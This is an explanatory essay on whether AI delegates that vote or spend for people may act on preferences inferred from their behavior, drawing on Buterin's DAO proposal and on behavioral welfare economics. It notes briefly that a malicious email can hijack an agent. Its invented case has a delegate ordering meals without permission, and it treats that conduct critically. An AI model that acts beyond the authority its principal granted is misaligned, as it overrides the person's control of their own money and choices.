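# Can an AI delegate legitimately act on preferences it infers from behavior?

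## What an AI delegate is and what legitimacy asks of it

An AI delegate is an AI system that acts or votes in the name of a person, called its principal. A program that books a restaurant table for someone is a delegate, but a chatbot that only recommends the restaurant is not. People have long handed such work to brokers, agents and proxies, usually with instructions. An AI delegate can work with far fewer instructions because it can infer what its principal tends to want from years of purchases, messages and past votes. Deciding whether it may legitimately act on those inferences is harder than deciding whether it can make them.

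### Agents that vote and agents that spend

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a fairly concrete version of the idea in a post on X in February 2026. He was writing about decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose members hold tokens and use them to vote on spending and rules. "There are many thousands of decisions to make, involving many domains of expertise," Buterin wrote, as Rodrigues (2026) reported in *Ethereum's Vitalik Buterin proposes AI 'stewards' to help reinvent DAO governance*. Most members have neither the time nor the skill to make them. The usual remedy is to delegate one's vote to someone more interested. According to the summary of his post in *Personal AI agents could solve DAO failures*, Buterin objects that a small group then ends up deciding everything, while its supporters lose all influence once they delegate.

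He would instead give each member a personal language model that infers their preferences from their writing, conversation history and direct statements, and casts all the votes. The agent should ask the member only when it is unsure how they would vote and considers the issue important, and it should supply the relevant context with the question. It would therefore guess when it is unsure about an issue it rates as minor, and it would not ask when it is confident but wrong. The agent makes both judgments itself, so the proposal relies heavily on its ability to notice what it doesn't know.

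The personal agent is one part of Buterin's larger plan. He also wants agents that pool what members know before anyone responds, because he does not think a DAO makes good decisions by averaging views that people formed separately. The plan also includes markets in which agents bet on proposals, and cryptography that makes votes harder to buy by letting members prove their right to vote without revealing how they voted.

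Passing a vote to someone else has a general form, liquid democracy. Each member either votes directly or passes the vote to another member, who may pass it on again. The path a vote takes is a delegation chain, and the person at the end has a voting weight equal to the number of votes they cast, their own included. If Ana passes her vote to Ben, and Ben passes both to Chloe, Chloe votes with a weight of three, though Ana may never have heard of her. Buterin's agents would cut every chain to one step, from the member to the member's own software, and nobody would collect anyone else's votes. (If all those agents run on the same underlying model, some of the concentration may come back by another route.)

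Actual delegation in a DAO only partly fits Buterin's diagnosis. House of Stake, the body through which holders of the NEAR blockchain's tokens vote, counted 425 addresses that had locked up tokens for voting power as of March 23, 2026. Only 139, about a third, passed that power to another address. Some delegates gathered substantial power and then barely voted, which is the sort of waste Buterin has in mind. But most holders kept their votes, and House of Stake concluded that people who lock tokens tend to want direct influence. This counts against a plan to have software vote for them, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because anyone too busy for governance presumably never locked tokens and so wasn't counted.

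NEAR has had its own plans for AI voters, which the NEAR Foundation has described as "digital twins" of token holders. House of Stake announced a research partnership with Stanford's OpenLab and wrote that it was "actively developing verifiable AI delegates" to raise participation and allocate money faster. Making them verifiable is an ambitious goal, and one of the partnership's research questions is whether checks on a blockchain can ensure that an agent acts openly and stays within set limits. A House of Stake working group also explored an assistant that might help people lock tokens, summarize and write proposals, recommend votes, and even vote autonomously. The assistant would change from an adviser into a delegate somewhere between recommending votes and casting them. House of Stake's published plan for April to December 2026 has no item for AI delegates, so it is hard to tell how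 close any of this is to use.

Most people will probably first meet a delegate that spends money, for example by reordering coffee or booking a cheap flight. Buterin (2026), in *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, described the limits he puts on his own agent. It can read his email and messages and write to him freely, but it can message anyone else only after he approves the message in a confirmation window. If the aim is to avoid large losses, he thinks it reasonable to let an agent attached to a cryptocurrency wallet spend up to $100 a day without confirmation. He wants both the human and the model to agree to risky actions, in the hope that they fail in different ways.

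His reasons are about security. A malicious email can hijack a model that reads it, and a cap limits what the attacker can take. The cap does not depend on how well the agent knows its owner's tastes, so an agent could spend $100 every day on things its owner dislikes and stay within the permitted range.

### Accuracy, endorsement and authority

A spending cap concerns authority, the permission a principal has given a delegate to act in a defined range of matters. Accuracy is how well the delegate predicts what the person would choose. Its natural measure is the match rate, the share of the person's later choices that the delegate predicts correctly. Endorsement is the person's approval, on reflection, of a choice or of the preference behind it. These three are easy to confuse, but a single invented case is enough to show how they differ.

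Mara has an AI delegate that orders her meals and votes on her behalf in her housing cooperative. She picks salad over pizza when she plans her meals in the morning, but pizza over salad late at night. She never picks soup when salad or pizza is available.

At eleven on Monday night, the delegate correctly predicts that Mara is about to order pizza and orders it for her. But she has never allowed it to order without being asked, and when she thinks it over at the weekend, she wishes it had not ordered the pizza.

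On Tuesday at the same hour, the delegate sends her a salad, still without permission. She would have picked something else, but after thinking it over that same weekend, she is glad it sent the salad. The delegate's choice has her endorsement, but it lacked both accuracy and authority.

On Wednesday Mara tells the delegate to order whatever dinner it thinks best, up to €15. It orders soup. She would not have chosen soup and does not approve of the choice afterward, but the delegate acted within the permission she gave it.

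Someone might object that permission and approval are harder to separate than the story suggests, because Mara's broad permission on Wednesday approved in advance whatever came of it. She did approve of the arrangement, and that matters for who bears the cost of a bad dinner. But this doesn't mean she approves of the soup, just as a client who gives a broker a free hand doesn't thereby approve of each trade. The objection works better for Tuesday, because the law of agency lets a principal ratify an unauthorized act afterward. Mara can forgive the salad, or even thank the delegate for it. But her approval came days later, so the delegate could not have relied on it at eleven at night. If it habitually acts first and hopes for approval, it risks wasting her money and her evening.

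The distinction matters because the failures need different repairs. More data about Mara's habits might have prevented the soup mistake, but it would not have helped on Monday, when the delegate already predicted her perfectly. In Buterin's voting proposal, inferring preferences from past writing serves accuracy, and the rule about asking when unsure mostly does too. The member gives the agent authority by switching it on. The proposal captures endorsement mainly by luck, if the agent asks about it or the member's writing expresses it. This is an advantage of reading someone's words as well as their purchase records. Mara may have told a friend that she wants to give up the late pizzas, which no order log would show.

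Gwern's *Guardian Angels* (2026), a proposal for highly personalized language models, has a similar tension. It says such a model should try to emulate its user's values and preferences, with the aim of amplifying the principal and not replacing them. Emulation is judged by its accuracy, and a perfect emulation of Mara at eleven at night would order the pizza. A fuller one would also reproduce her misgivings. The designer would still have to decide whether the model should act on the craving or the misgivings, however accurate the emulation was.

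Voting on Mara's behalf is harder for the delegate than ordering her meals. It sees hundreds of meal orders and can learn of a mistake within a day, but the cooperative might hold only six votes a year and replace its boiler once in two decades. Suppose the delegate correctly predicts nine of her first twelve votes, or 75%. With so few votes, a standard 95% confidence interval for its underlying accuracy runs from about 43% to 95%, so it might be excellent or worse than a coin flip. A wrong vote also affects her neighbors, and if two of them have passed their votes to her, a bad guess about Mara counts three times. They therefore have an interest in what she has permitted the delegate to do. So does the cooperative, whose rules might not allow software to vote at all.

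### What a choice reveals

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the theory behind inferring preferences from choices in a 1938 article on consumer behavior. Economists of the time explained demand through utility, a measure of satisfaction that nobody could observe directly. Samuelson proposed starting from purchases instead. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and buys the first, the purchase reveals a preference for the first over the second. A revealed preference is a ranking of options inferred from what someone chose when other options were available, whereas a stated preference is a ranking or rule that the person expresses in words.

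For such a ranking to make sense, the choices must be consistent. Samuelson's condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks A when B is available will pick B only when A is unavailable.

Suppose loaves and apples cost €1 each and a shopper spends €10 on six loaves and four apples. The shopper could have bought four loaves and six apples for the same price but didn't. A month later apples cost €2, and the shopper pays €16 for four loaves and six apples. This breaks the axiom because the first basket would have cost only €14. If bread had doubled in price instead, the first basket would have cost €16 and the second €14, so a shopper with only €14 could have switched to the second without breaking the axiom.

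In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that when a finite record of prices and purchases passes a related test, one that also rules out longer circles (A over B, B over C, C over A), some utility function exists that all those purchases maximize. An economist can then use the record to ask whether a new tax, for example, leaves the shopper better or worse off by the shopper's own ranking. Economists also treated choice as a guide to welfare because they could observe purchases but not satisfaction. People tend to know their own circumstances better than an official does, and a policy that follows their choices leaves less room for the official's tastes.

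Still, we need an extra assumption to get from "Mara picks A over B" to "Mara is better off with A". Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that people sometimes choose out of commitment and against their own interest. Mara, who lives on the ground floor, might vote for an elevator that she will help pay for and never use. Her vote is good evidence of how she wants her delegate to vote on elevators, but poor evidence of what makes her life go better.

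A delegate that works from real records faces two practical problems. A log entry that reads "pizza, 23:10" doesn't show what Mara prefers unless the log also records what else she could have ordered. If the salad place closes at ten, the entry is not evidence that she prefers pizza to salad. The theory also assumes that a person's ranking stays the same over time. Someone who picks salad in January and pizza in June may simply have changed their mind, which isn't irrational.

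Neither problem explains Mara's choices, since both dishes are available each time and she goes back and forth between them every day. Her choices break the weak axiom, so no single ranking of salad and pizza fits them. They vary with the hour, which is an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the choice setting that can sway a choice without being one of the options. A delegate built only to predict her can easily learn to use the time of day, and its match rate may come close to 100%. But if Mara asks it to order something for Friday without saying when she will eat, it can't use the hour to decide between salad and pizza. Her record does show that she chooses either one over soup at every hour.

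## Deciding which choices show what a person endorses

No single ranking fits Mara's orders. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (working paper 2008, journal article 2009), the economists Bernheim and Rangel keep every comparison that a person's choices never contradict and leave the rest open. Their approach would let the designer of Mara's delegate put off for as long as possible deciding whether the morning Mara or the night Mara is the real one.

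### From a record of choices to a ranking

Their basic unit is the generalized choice situation, written (X, d), where X is the set of available options and d is the ancillary condition under which the person chooses. A choice correspondence, C, lists what the person is willing to pick in each situation. For Mara, C({salad, pizza}, morning) is salad and C({salad, pizza}, night) is pizza.

Someone then has to decide which situations count as guidance. Within that set, the unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available. x can rank above y even if the person always chooses a third option.

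Here is what Mara picks from every menu that offers her a real choice:

| Menu | Morning | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, pizza | Salad | Pizza |
| Salad, soup | Salad | Salad |
| Pizza, soup | Pizza | Pizza |
| Salad, pizza, soup | Salad | Pizza |

If we count all eight situations, salad and pizza both rank above soup, but neither ranks above the other, because the person chooses each at some hour when the other is available. Dropping the night column makes the ranking salad, pizza, soup, while dropping the morning column instead makes it pizza, salad, soup. The table gives no reason to drop one column rather than the other.

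A ranking that goes around in a circle would be useless to a delegate, which could swap one meal for a "better" one forever. P* can't do this, given two weak assumptions: every finite menu appears among the counted situations under at least one condition, and the person always picks something. Suppose P* put salad above pizza, pizza above soup and soup above salad. Offer Mara all three. She can't pick pizza because salad is there, or soup because pizza is there, or salad because soup is there. She would have to pick nothing, which contradicts the second assumption. (If she can skip dinner, skipping is itself an option and belongs on the menu.)

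The assumption about menus matters in practice because a delegate might learn only from questions that compare two options at a time. Suppose a traveler picks the train over the coach, the coach over the plane and the plane over the train. From those answers alone, P* does form a cycle, and every option has another above it. Observing that the traveler picks the train when all three are available removes the cycle. The train still ranks above the coach and the coach above the plane, but the train and the plane are now unranked relative to each other, so the train is the only option with nothing above it.

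Bernheim and Rangel also call P* the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice. If P* does not rank x above y, the person has chosen y at least once when x was available. Ranking x above y would imply that this choice was a poor one. So a criterion that never overrules a counted choice can't contain a ranking that P* lacks.

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim later showed that P* is the only criterion that avoids circular rankings, respects every uncontradicted comparison and never faults an option on a menu from which the person chose it. The result depends mostly on the last requirement, which is only as attractive as the list of situations that count, because P* protects a confused choice on that list as firmly as a careful one.

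### Telling options from conditions

A designer first has to decide which details are part of the meal and which are part of the setting in which Mara chooses it. If every detail counted as part of the option, no option would ever appear twice, and past choices would be no guide. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking whether a feature keeps its meaning when someone else chooses. A car's color does, so it is part of the option. The hour at which Mara decides is part of the setting, because it loses its meaning when the delegate decides for her.

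In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) treats hunger while choosing as an ancillary condition and hunger while eating as part of what the person gets. Mara's record may therefore contain less conflict than it seems to. If she orders salad in the morning to eat at noon, and pizza at midnight to eat at once, the two meals are different options and her choices don't conflict. They conflict only if she plans a salad for eleven at night and then, at eleven, wants pizza. The rest of this section assumes that she does, but a delegate could find out only by recording both when she places each order and when she plans to eat it.

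A drawback of ignoring who makes a choice is that people sometimes care who makes it. Bernheim describes someone who always splits a prize fairly with a partner, purely to avoid guilt, and who might be happier if somebody else imposed an unfair split. That person's own choices could never reveal this. A delegate can face the same problem even when buying a birthday present, which may be worth less to everyone involved if software picked it.

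### Removing suspect choices

Breaking Mara's tie means disregarding either her night choices or her morning ones. Bernheim and Rangel would allow this given evidence that she misunderstood her options, a situation they call suspect. She might have noticed only a few of the options, forgotten a relevant fact, forecast the consequences wrongly or been slow to learn from experience. They also mention impairments that stop people from doing what they want to do. They call a choice a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and it contradicts their choices in sound ones.

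Evidence that a person misunderstood their options has to come from outside the choices themselves. In one example, someone picks x after hearing the options described, but picks y when part of the description is in writing. The two choices conflict, and on their own they give no reason to trust either. If the room turns out to have been too dark to read in, x looks like the better guide.

Regret is fairly weak evidence that a choice was a mistake. Bernheim imagines Norma, who picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples. If she opens it and says she would have been happier with apples, her view may have changed, but if she says she thought the box held bananas, she has identified a memory error. By this standard, Mara's wish at the weekend that the delegate hadn't ordered pizza does not disqualify her night choices, but her saying that she had thought the salad place was closed would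 disqualify them.

A quiz can sometimes help show which choices to trust. Bernheim describes an experiment in which he, Ambuehl and Lusardi compared how people valued equivalent investments under simple and complex descriptions. In his illustration, one investment is $10 growing at 6% a day for 15 days, and the other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. The two are the same apart from rounding, so a person who would pay different prices for them is reacting to the description. The difference alone doesn't show which price to trust, but if the person also fails a test on compound interest, there is a reason to disregard the choices about the $10 investment and keep the others. An AI delegate that handles loans could run a similar check.

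Bernheim holds other economists to this standard too. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers buy less when price tags include sales tax, and they treated purchases made when the tags omitted it as mistakes. Bernheim objects that shoppers leaving the store knew about the tax, so the new tags may have changed what they thought about without correcting any error. A delegate that meets this standard will rarely be able to discard a choice as mistaken.

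It is especially demanding for present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards. In the usual model, a person counts today's pleasure in full and multiplies all later pleasure by a factor β below 1, on top of an ordinary discount factor δ for each period of delay. If β is 0.7 and δ is close to 1, ten units of pleasure tonight beat twelve tomorrow, because 12 × 0.7 is 8.4. A day earlier, both pleasures are in the future, so the person compares 7 with 8.4 and would rather wait. Economists who use the model often treat β as a bias and side with the earlier choice, which for Mara is the salad.

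Bernheim and Rangel don't accept the reversal itself as proof of error. Temptation may distort Mara's judgment at night, but she may also overthink food in the morning and appreciate pizza properly only when it is close. Bernheim later wondered whether economists who favor the long-run view are just successful workaholics who want everyone else to live as they do.

The delegate could ask Mara which of her choices should count, but it would have to ask before she makes the later choice. Her answer would then be another decision made at a distance from the food, so it couldn't show impartially that distance improves judgment. If the delegate counts her answer without deleting any other choices, P* may lose rankings but can't gain any, because her answer is one more choice that might contradict them.

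Going by the majority of choices works no better. If Mara has ordered on 80 nights and 20 mornings, pizza is by far her most frequent choice, but mostly because she opens the app more often at night. She could also understand her options best in the setting where she orders less often.

Bernheim and Rangel treat addiction differently because they can identify a fault in how the choices are made. They cite neuroscience showing that repeated drug use disrupts a brain system that learns which cues predict rewards, so choices made near those cues rest on bad information. A craving for pizza isn't evidence of a comparable fault. Unless other evidence turns up, we keep both of Mara's columns and leave the pair unranked.

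When suspicion is reasonable but evidence is thin, they would label a situation provisionally suspect and check how much depends on that label. In Mara's case, soup comes last however the dispute about the night orders is resolved, so a delegate can rule it out without waiting. When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with advanced dementia, they suggest substituting the choices of similar people whose decision-making is sound. This is openly paternalistic. A delegate that fills gaps in one person's record with other people's data does something similar, usually without anyone having established that the person's judgment has failed.

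### Choices with frames

Salant and Rubinstein (2008) independently developed a very similar framework in *(A, f)*. They pair a set of options A with a frame f, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. Their examples of frames include a default option, the order of a list, advertising and a deadline.

Salant and Rubinstein's ranking puts x above y if the person picks x from a menu of just those two in every frame, whereas P* also checks every larger menu. The two rankings agree about Mara, but they can differ when a large menu overwhelms someone. Suppose a shopper takes strawberry jam whenever the shelf holds only one or two flavors, but buys nothing when it holds thirty. Salant and Rubinstein's relation ranks the jam above buying nothing. P* leaves the two unranked because the shopper once bought nothing when strawberry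 was available. Their relation ranks more pairs than P*, but it can be circular, as with the traveler's train, coach and plane, unless the choices meet further conditions.

They focus more than Bernheim and Rangel on what is lost when nobody records the frame. One of their imagined choosers multiplies the appeal of each option by the number of advertisements for it. If salad has an appeal of 2 and pizza has an appeal of 1, this person chooses pizza when there are three ads for pizza and one for salad. Any option can win with enough advertising, so a record of choices that omits the ads reveals no ranking. A delegate that also counted the ads could work out that salad appeals to this person twice as much as pizza.

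Another of their choosers looks only at the few most noticeable options and picks the best of those. If Mara prefers curry to pizza but the app lists curry last, she will order pizza when she is rushed and curry when she reads the whole menu. P* leaves the two dishes unranked. It would also leave them unranked if she preferred pizza and curry were easier to notice, because it does not distinguish attention from preference. Only a record of how much of the menu she read could separate the two cases.

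### Running the method inside a delegate

To use P*, a delegate would need to store more than most order histories contain. For each choice, it would record the full menu, including the option of buying nothing, along with the times of ordering and eating, the display order, and any default or advertising. If every situation counts, P* requires only the menu and the choice. The other details become necessary when someone wants to exclude a suspect choice and has to find all the others made in the same circumstances.

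Missing data can lead to contradictory rankings. If Mara has never seen soup and curry on the same menu, she has never chosen either one when the other was available, and a program that didn't check for this would rank each above the other. Bernheim and Rangel avoid this problem by assuming that their analyst knows, from data or from a theory, what the person would choose from every finite menu.

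No delegate will know that from records alone. Forty dishes make 780 pairs and ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 settings, which gives almost 800,000 combinations to check. Even if each order compares one dish with the 39 others, 300 orders a year cover fewer than 12,000 combinations. The delegate has to predict the rest, so its version of P* would be only as reliable as those predictions. Bernheim warns that economists' models of behavior often predict poorly in settings unlike the ones that produced their data.

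Requiring that Mara never pick soup when salad is available also makes the ranking fragile. If she taps the wrong dish once in every hundred orders on average, the chance of at least one slip in a hundred orders is about 63%, and a single slip toward soup can permanently erase the ranking. On the other hand, 60 menus without a soup order are still compatible with her choosing it nearly 5% of the time. A designer might instead rank salad above soup if she picks soup less than 2% of the time on every menu that offers both. Because her shares on any one menu add up to 100%, the rankings could form a circle only with more than 50 dishes, which most delegates could tolerate. But this rule sometimes overrules her actual choice, and the rare soup order might have been the one time she read the ingredients.

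Counting choices made under more conditions can only remove rankings, and it can remove nearly all of them. Bernheim and Rangel show this for present bias, counting every conceivable way of staging a decision over time. In a mild case, with periods of a day, β = 0.95 and δ practically 1, their formula ranks a reward 30 days away above one today only if it is about 4.7 times as large, measured in satisfaction. A reward a year away must be roughly 135 million times as large, because someone could design a series of daily temptations that each take another 5% off the value of waiting. If we count only decisions that the person makes once and can't revisit, the reward a year away need be only about 5% larger. The person is the same in both calculations, so the ranking here depends almost entirely on which situations the designer counts.

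Ambiguity isn't always that damaging. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov studied default contribution rates in American workplace pensions, where employees act as if opting out were extremely burdensome. Whether an analyst should take that burden at face value is disputed, but the best default turned out to depend surprisingly little on the answer. The burden matters only for people who actually opt out, and for most of them it is low.

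When two options remain unranked, an economist can simply report that the comparison is ambiguous, but Mara's delegate still has to get her dinner. When money is involved, an ambiguous record can still produce a usable rule. Bernheim gives the example of a man with football tickets whose lowest acceptable price varies between $50 and $60 depending on how the question is asked. His delegate could safely sell above $60 and refuse below $50. Between those prices, his choices don't justify either action, so the delegate needs an instruction or an answer from him.

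A delegate would be mistaken to treat options that P* leaves unranked as equally good and pick one at random. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who chooses the best available option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. The person's choice from any pair reverses with mood, so P* ranks none of the options. Given three options, this person never chooses the middle one, but a delegate picking at random would choose it a third of the time.

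### Where choice and endorsement part

Even a complete P* would rank options by what Mara chooses. Bernheim gives several reasons to respect such a ranking: choice may be the best available sign of well-being, societies that defer to choice may do better overall, or people may simply have a right to what they would choose. None of these reasons depends on whether she approves of the choice on reflection. Salant and Rubinstein are more doubtful that choice indicates even well-being, which they regard as independent of choice in principle.

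The gap between what a person chooses and what she endorses is easiest to see when her choices never conflict. Suppose Mara never cooks when delivery is available, and every Sunday she wishes she did. P* unambiguously ranks delivery above cooking, so a delegate that relied on it would keep ordering delivery.

In a similar case, Bernheim reads "I wish I could get myself to stop drinking so much" as a sign that the speaker would choose soda if it were possible to commit in advance. Likewise, if Mara would accept a lock on her delivery app when offered one on Sunday, she chooses cooking in at least one situation. This is a fair way to take her wish into account, and a delegate could offer her the lock. But accepting it would only make delivery and cooking unranked. To rank cooking higher, someone would have to show that her weekday choices were suspect, and her disapproval of them isn't enough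 to show that.

Robert Sugden raises a different objection in *The Community of Advantage*. *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (Thoma 2021) describes him as objecting that most work in this field relies on the hidden preferences of a rational agent inside the person. Sugden would instead judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim 2021) answers these criticisms and argues that Sugden's alternative has its own limitations.

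The charge is stronger against attempts to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors than against P*, which is defined only in terms of choices. Bernheim had already rejected "true preferences" in his 2016 article. He thinks it more likely that people weigh the many aspects of their experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weights depend on the setting. Deleting suspect choices brings back some outside judgment, because somebody has to decide what a correct understanding of the menu would have been, but this is a factual judgment that Mara can check.

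If Bernheim is right, more data may never show whether Mara prefers salad or pizza, because she has no settled preference to discover and forms one only when she decides. If the delegate asks her, she will give a real answer, but it will depend partly on the time of day.

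## Correcting choices that look like mistakes

If either Mara's morning salads or her late pizzas were mistakes, her delegate could correct them, and her record would be consistent. Preference purification attempts this by reconstructing what a person would have chosen without errors of attention, information, reasoning or self-control, and treating the result as the person's real preference. The method may appeal to designers because it could rank options that P* leaves unranked, but it works only if such a preference exists.

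Mara's habit is fairly ordinary. Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. When the delivery time was the same, workers choosing in the late afternoon were more likely than those choosing after lunch to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple. Hunger is a good explanation, since hungry people pay more attention to filling food. But Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that we can't conclude from this whether the apple or the Mars bar was the right choice.

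The same problem comes up with prices. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for. They asked other students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, so the gap looks irrational, but neither price is obviously the mistaken one.

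### The cafeteria and the unconscious patient

Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularized "nudging" people toward better choices, imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter. The director can't give customers what they would choose on their own, because that depends on how she arranges the counter. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should arrange it to make customers better off "as judged by themselves". Since the customers' choices don't reliably reveal that judgment, she has to work out what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control, but Sunstein and Thaler don't explain how. A shopping agent has the same problem whenever it decides which product to show first.

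*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) offers a procedure for correcting choices that look like mistakes. Its typical user is a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier, conflicting survey answers to go on.

Suppose the patient once answered three questions. She would accept an operation that either cures or kills if the chance of a cure was at least 90% for moderate pain, or at least 80% for severe pain. She would accept an operation for moderate pain that could at worst leave her in severe pain if the chance of a cure was at least 65%.

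Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, gives each outcome a score and weights it by the outcome's probability. With death at 0 and full health at 1, her 90% answer puts moderate pain at 0.90 and her 80% answer puts severe pain at 0.80. Moderate pain is then halfway between severe pain and full health, so she should have been content with a 50% chance in the remaining question. Her 65% instead implies a score for moderate pain of 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.80, or 0.93. *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble* (Oliver, 2003) reports that conflicts in this direction are common in such surveys.

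Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose, offers one explanation for choices that look like mistakes. People give losses more weight than equal gains. They also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains. In their formulas, a 90% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.71, and a 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 0.17.

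To fit the model, the physician assumes that the patient takes moderate pain as her starting point, so that a cure is a gain and death is a loss. Call the score of moderate pain u. At a 90% chance of a cure she is only just willing to have the operation, so the gain and the loss must balance:

0.71 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.17 × u

This gives a score, u, of about 0.65. The physician then keeps that score, drops the factor of 2.25, replaces the distorted weights with the real probabilities, and picks the treatment with the highest expected score.

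Now suppose the available operation has a 75% chance of curing her and a 25% chance of killing her, and that without it she will wake in moderate pain. She said she would need a 90% chance of a cure, which rules the operation out. Under the purified score of 0.65, she would have the operation, because 0.75 is higher.

The result also depends on which biases the physician removes:

| Bias removed | Score of moderate pain from her 90% answer | Score of moderate pain from her 65% answer |
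|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Loss aversion | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Loss aversion and probability weighting | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Removing only loss aversion makes her answers agree and rules out the operation. Removing both biases leaves her answers further apart than at the start and favors the operation.

The experimental evidence is mixed too. Bleichrodt and colleagues found in an experiment that their correction removed the discrepancy between two standard ways of eliciting such scores. Oliver asked 30 people, all students or graduates, about gambles with years of life and tried five corrections. Only the correction for loss aversion alone made their answers more consistent. A sample that small and narrow can't settle the matter, but the weighting formulas also rest on little data, since Tversky and Kahneman estimated them from 25 people's responses to gambles for money. Anyone who uses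 those formulas to override what a patient said about risking her life needs a good deal of faith in them.

Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend corrected scores only when nobody can go through the conflicting answers with the person. An unconscious patient meets that condition, but most delegates can message their principal.

### Looking for the error

Infante and colleagues doubt that people who give such answers have made any mistake in reasoning. They use a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. In the first choice, people can take $500,000 for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. In the second, they can take an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, and many of the same people take the chance of $2.5 million. This combination violates expected utility theory, because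 in both choices the riskier option just swaps an 11% chance of $500,000 for a 10% chance of $2.5 million.

Prospect theory easily explains the pattern. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, lowering an outcome's probability from 100% to 99% reduces its weight about ten times as much as lowering it from 11% to 10%. Purification treats this difference as an error to correct. But the experimenter has just told these people the exact probabilities, and they could presumably repeat them. Although they choose as if they had false beliefs about the odds, their choices are poor evidence that they do.

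Thoma (2023) argues in *Merely Means Paternalist* that the method fails even if expected utility is the right standard for choice and prospect theory the right description of it. Thoma objects that the fitted scores may not measure what the method needs them to measure, and that the method imposes risk neutrality. Part of the patient's 90% might express a considered reluctance to gamble with her life, and the physician would correct for that reluctance along with the bias.

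The statistician Leonard Savage found the Allais pattern attractive, even though it violates his own axioms. He then redescribed the gambles as draws from 100 numbered tickets and noticed that, within each pair, 89 tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. For the other 11, he asked whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he changed his choice in the second pair and felt that he had corrected an error.

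Infante and colleagues reply that Savage found a consistent set of preferences he could accept, and that reflecting differently might have led him to change the other choice instead. This seems right, but Savage did the reflecting himself, so he endorsed the new preference. If software had made the same change for him, he might have had good reason to complain.

Infante and colleagues allow the physician to adjust the survey answers until they fit a usable model. They call this regularization and compare it to a model of unemployment that assigns every job seeker a single home. Someone with two addresses has to be recorded at one of them, but nobody claims to have discovered that person's true home. In later work on regularization, Sugden argues that this approach makes the decision-maker's own value judgments explicit, whereas describing them as true preferences would disguise them as facts.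 The physician could still operate, but he would have to say that the attitude to risk behind the decision was his own.

### A perfect reasoner at the counter

The cafeteria director needs to know which errors people make, but she also needs their preferences without those errors to stay the same whatever she puts at the front of the counter. Otherwise, the corrected preferences still depend on the arrangement she is using them to choose. Sunstein and Thaler take this stability for granted.

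Infante and colleagues test the assumption with two invented customers. Joe takes whichever is at the front, cream cake or fruit. SuperReasoner has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact, but is otherwise the same as Joe, including in his feelings.

SuperReasoner knows how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If this knowledge and his values settle which is better, he will choose that dessert wherever it is displayed. But if they don't settle it, he would still feel Joe's pull toward the dessert at the front and could follow it without breaking any rule of sound reasoning. His choices could therefore change with the display even though he never makes a mistake.

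If a rational person must be able to rank any two options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. There is no reason to think that Joe already has that ranking or that the director could discover it. A common argument for requiring such rankings is that people without them are easy to exploit, since they might pay for a series of swaps and end up where they began. But someone without a ranking can avoid this by refusing every swap.

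The story shows that purification needs reason to settle choices like the one between cake and fruit. It doesn't prove that reason fails to do so, but Infante and colleagues know of no argument that it always succeeds. They say purification treats each of us as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology. Nobody in the debate believes this literally. Their objection is that the method makes sense only if people have a hidden capacity for perfectly consistent judgment, which psychologists have not found. Dividing the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one doesn't supply this capacity, because the slow system may have evolved to help the fast one with hard problems and may be unable to make every decision alone.

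### Purification without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who coined the term "preference purification", replied that purifying preferences doesn't require assuming an inner agent. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to conclude that Joe really prefers fruit, and Joe himself can confirm or dispute the account of what matters most to him.

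*'On the Econ within'*, a rejoinder by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), describes Joe more fully. He also values small pleasures and thinks people can be too strict about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat the fruit. As with Mara, if someone asked him which of these moments shows the real Joe, his answer would also depend on the setting.

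This is a good answer for their Joe, but Hausman's Joe might be someone who regrets eating the cake and would never regret missing it. A delegate would need to know which of them it works for. Purchase records can't show this, and complaints may mislead as well. If Joe always gets the cake, he can only regret eating it, so the delegate will hear only complaints about eating it, even if he would also have regretted missing it.

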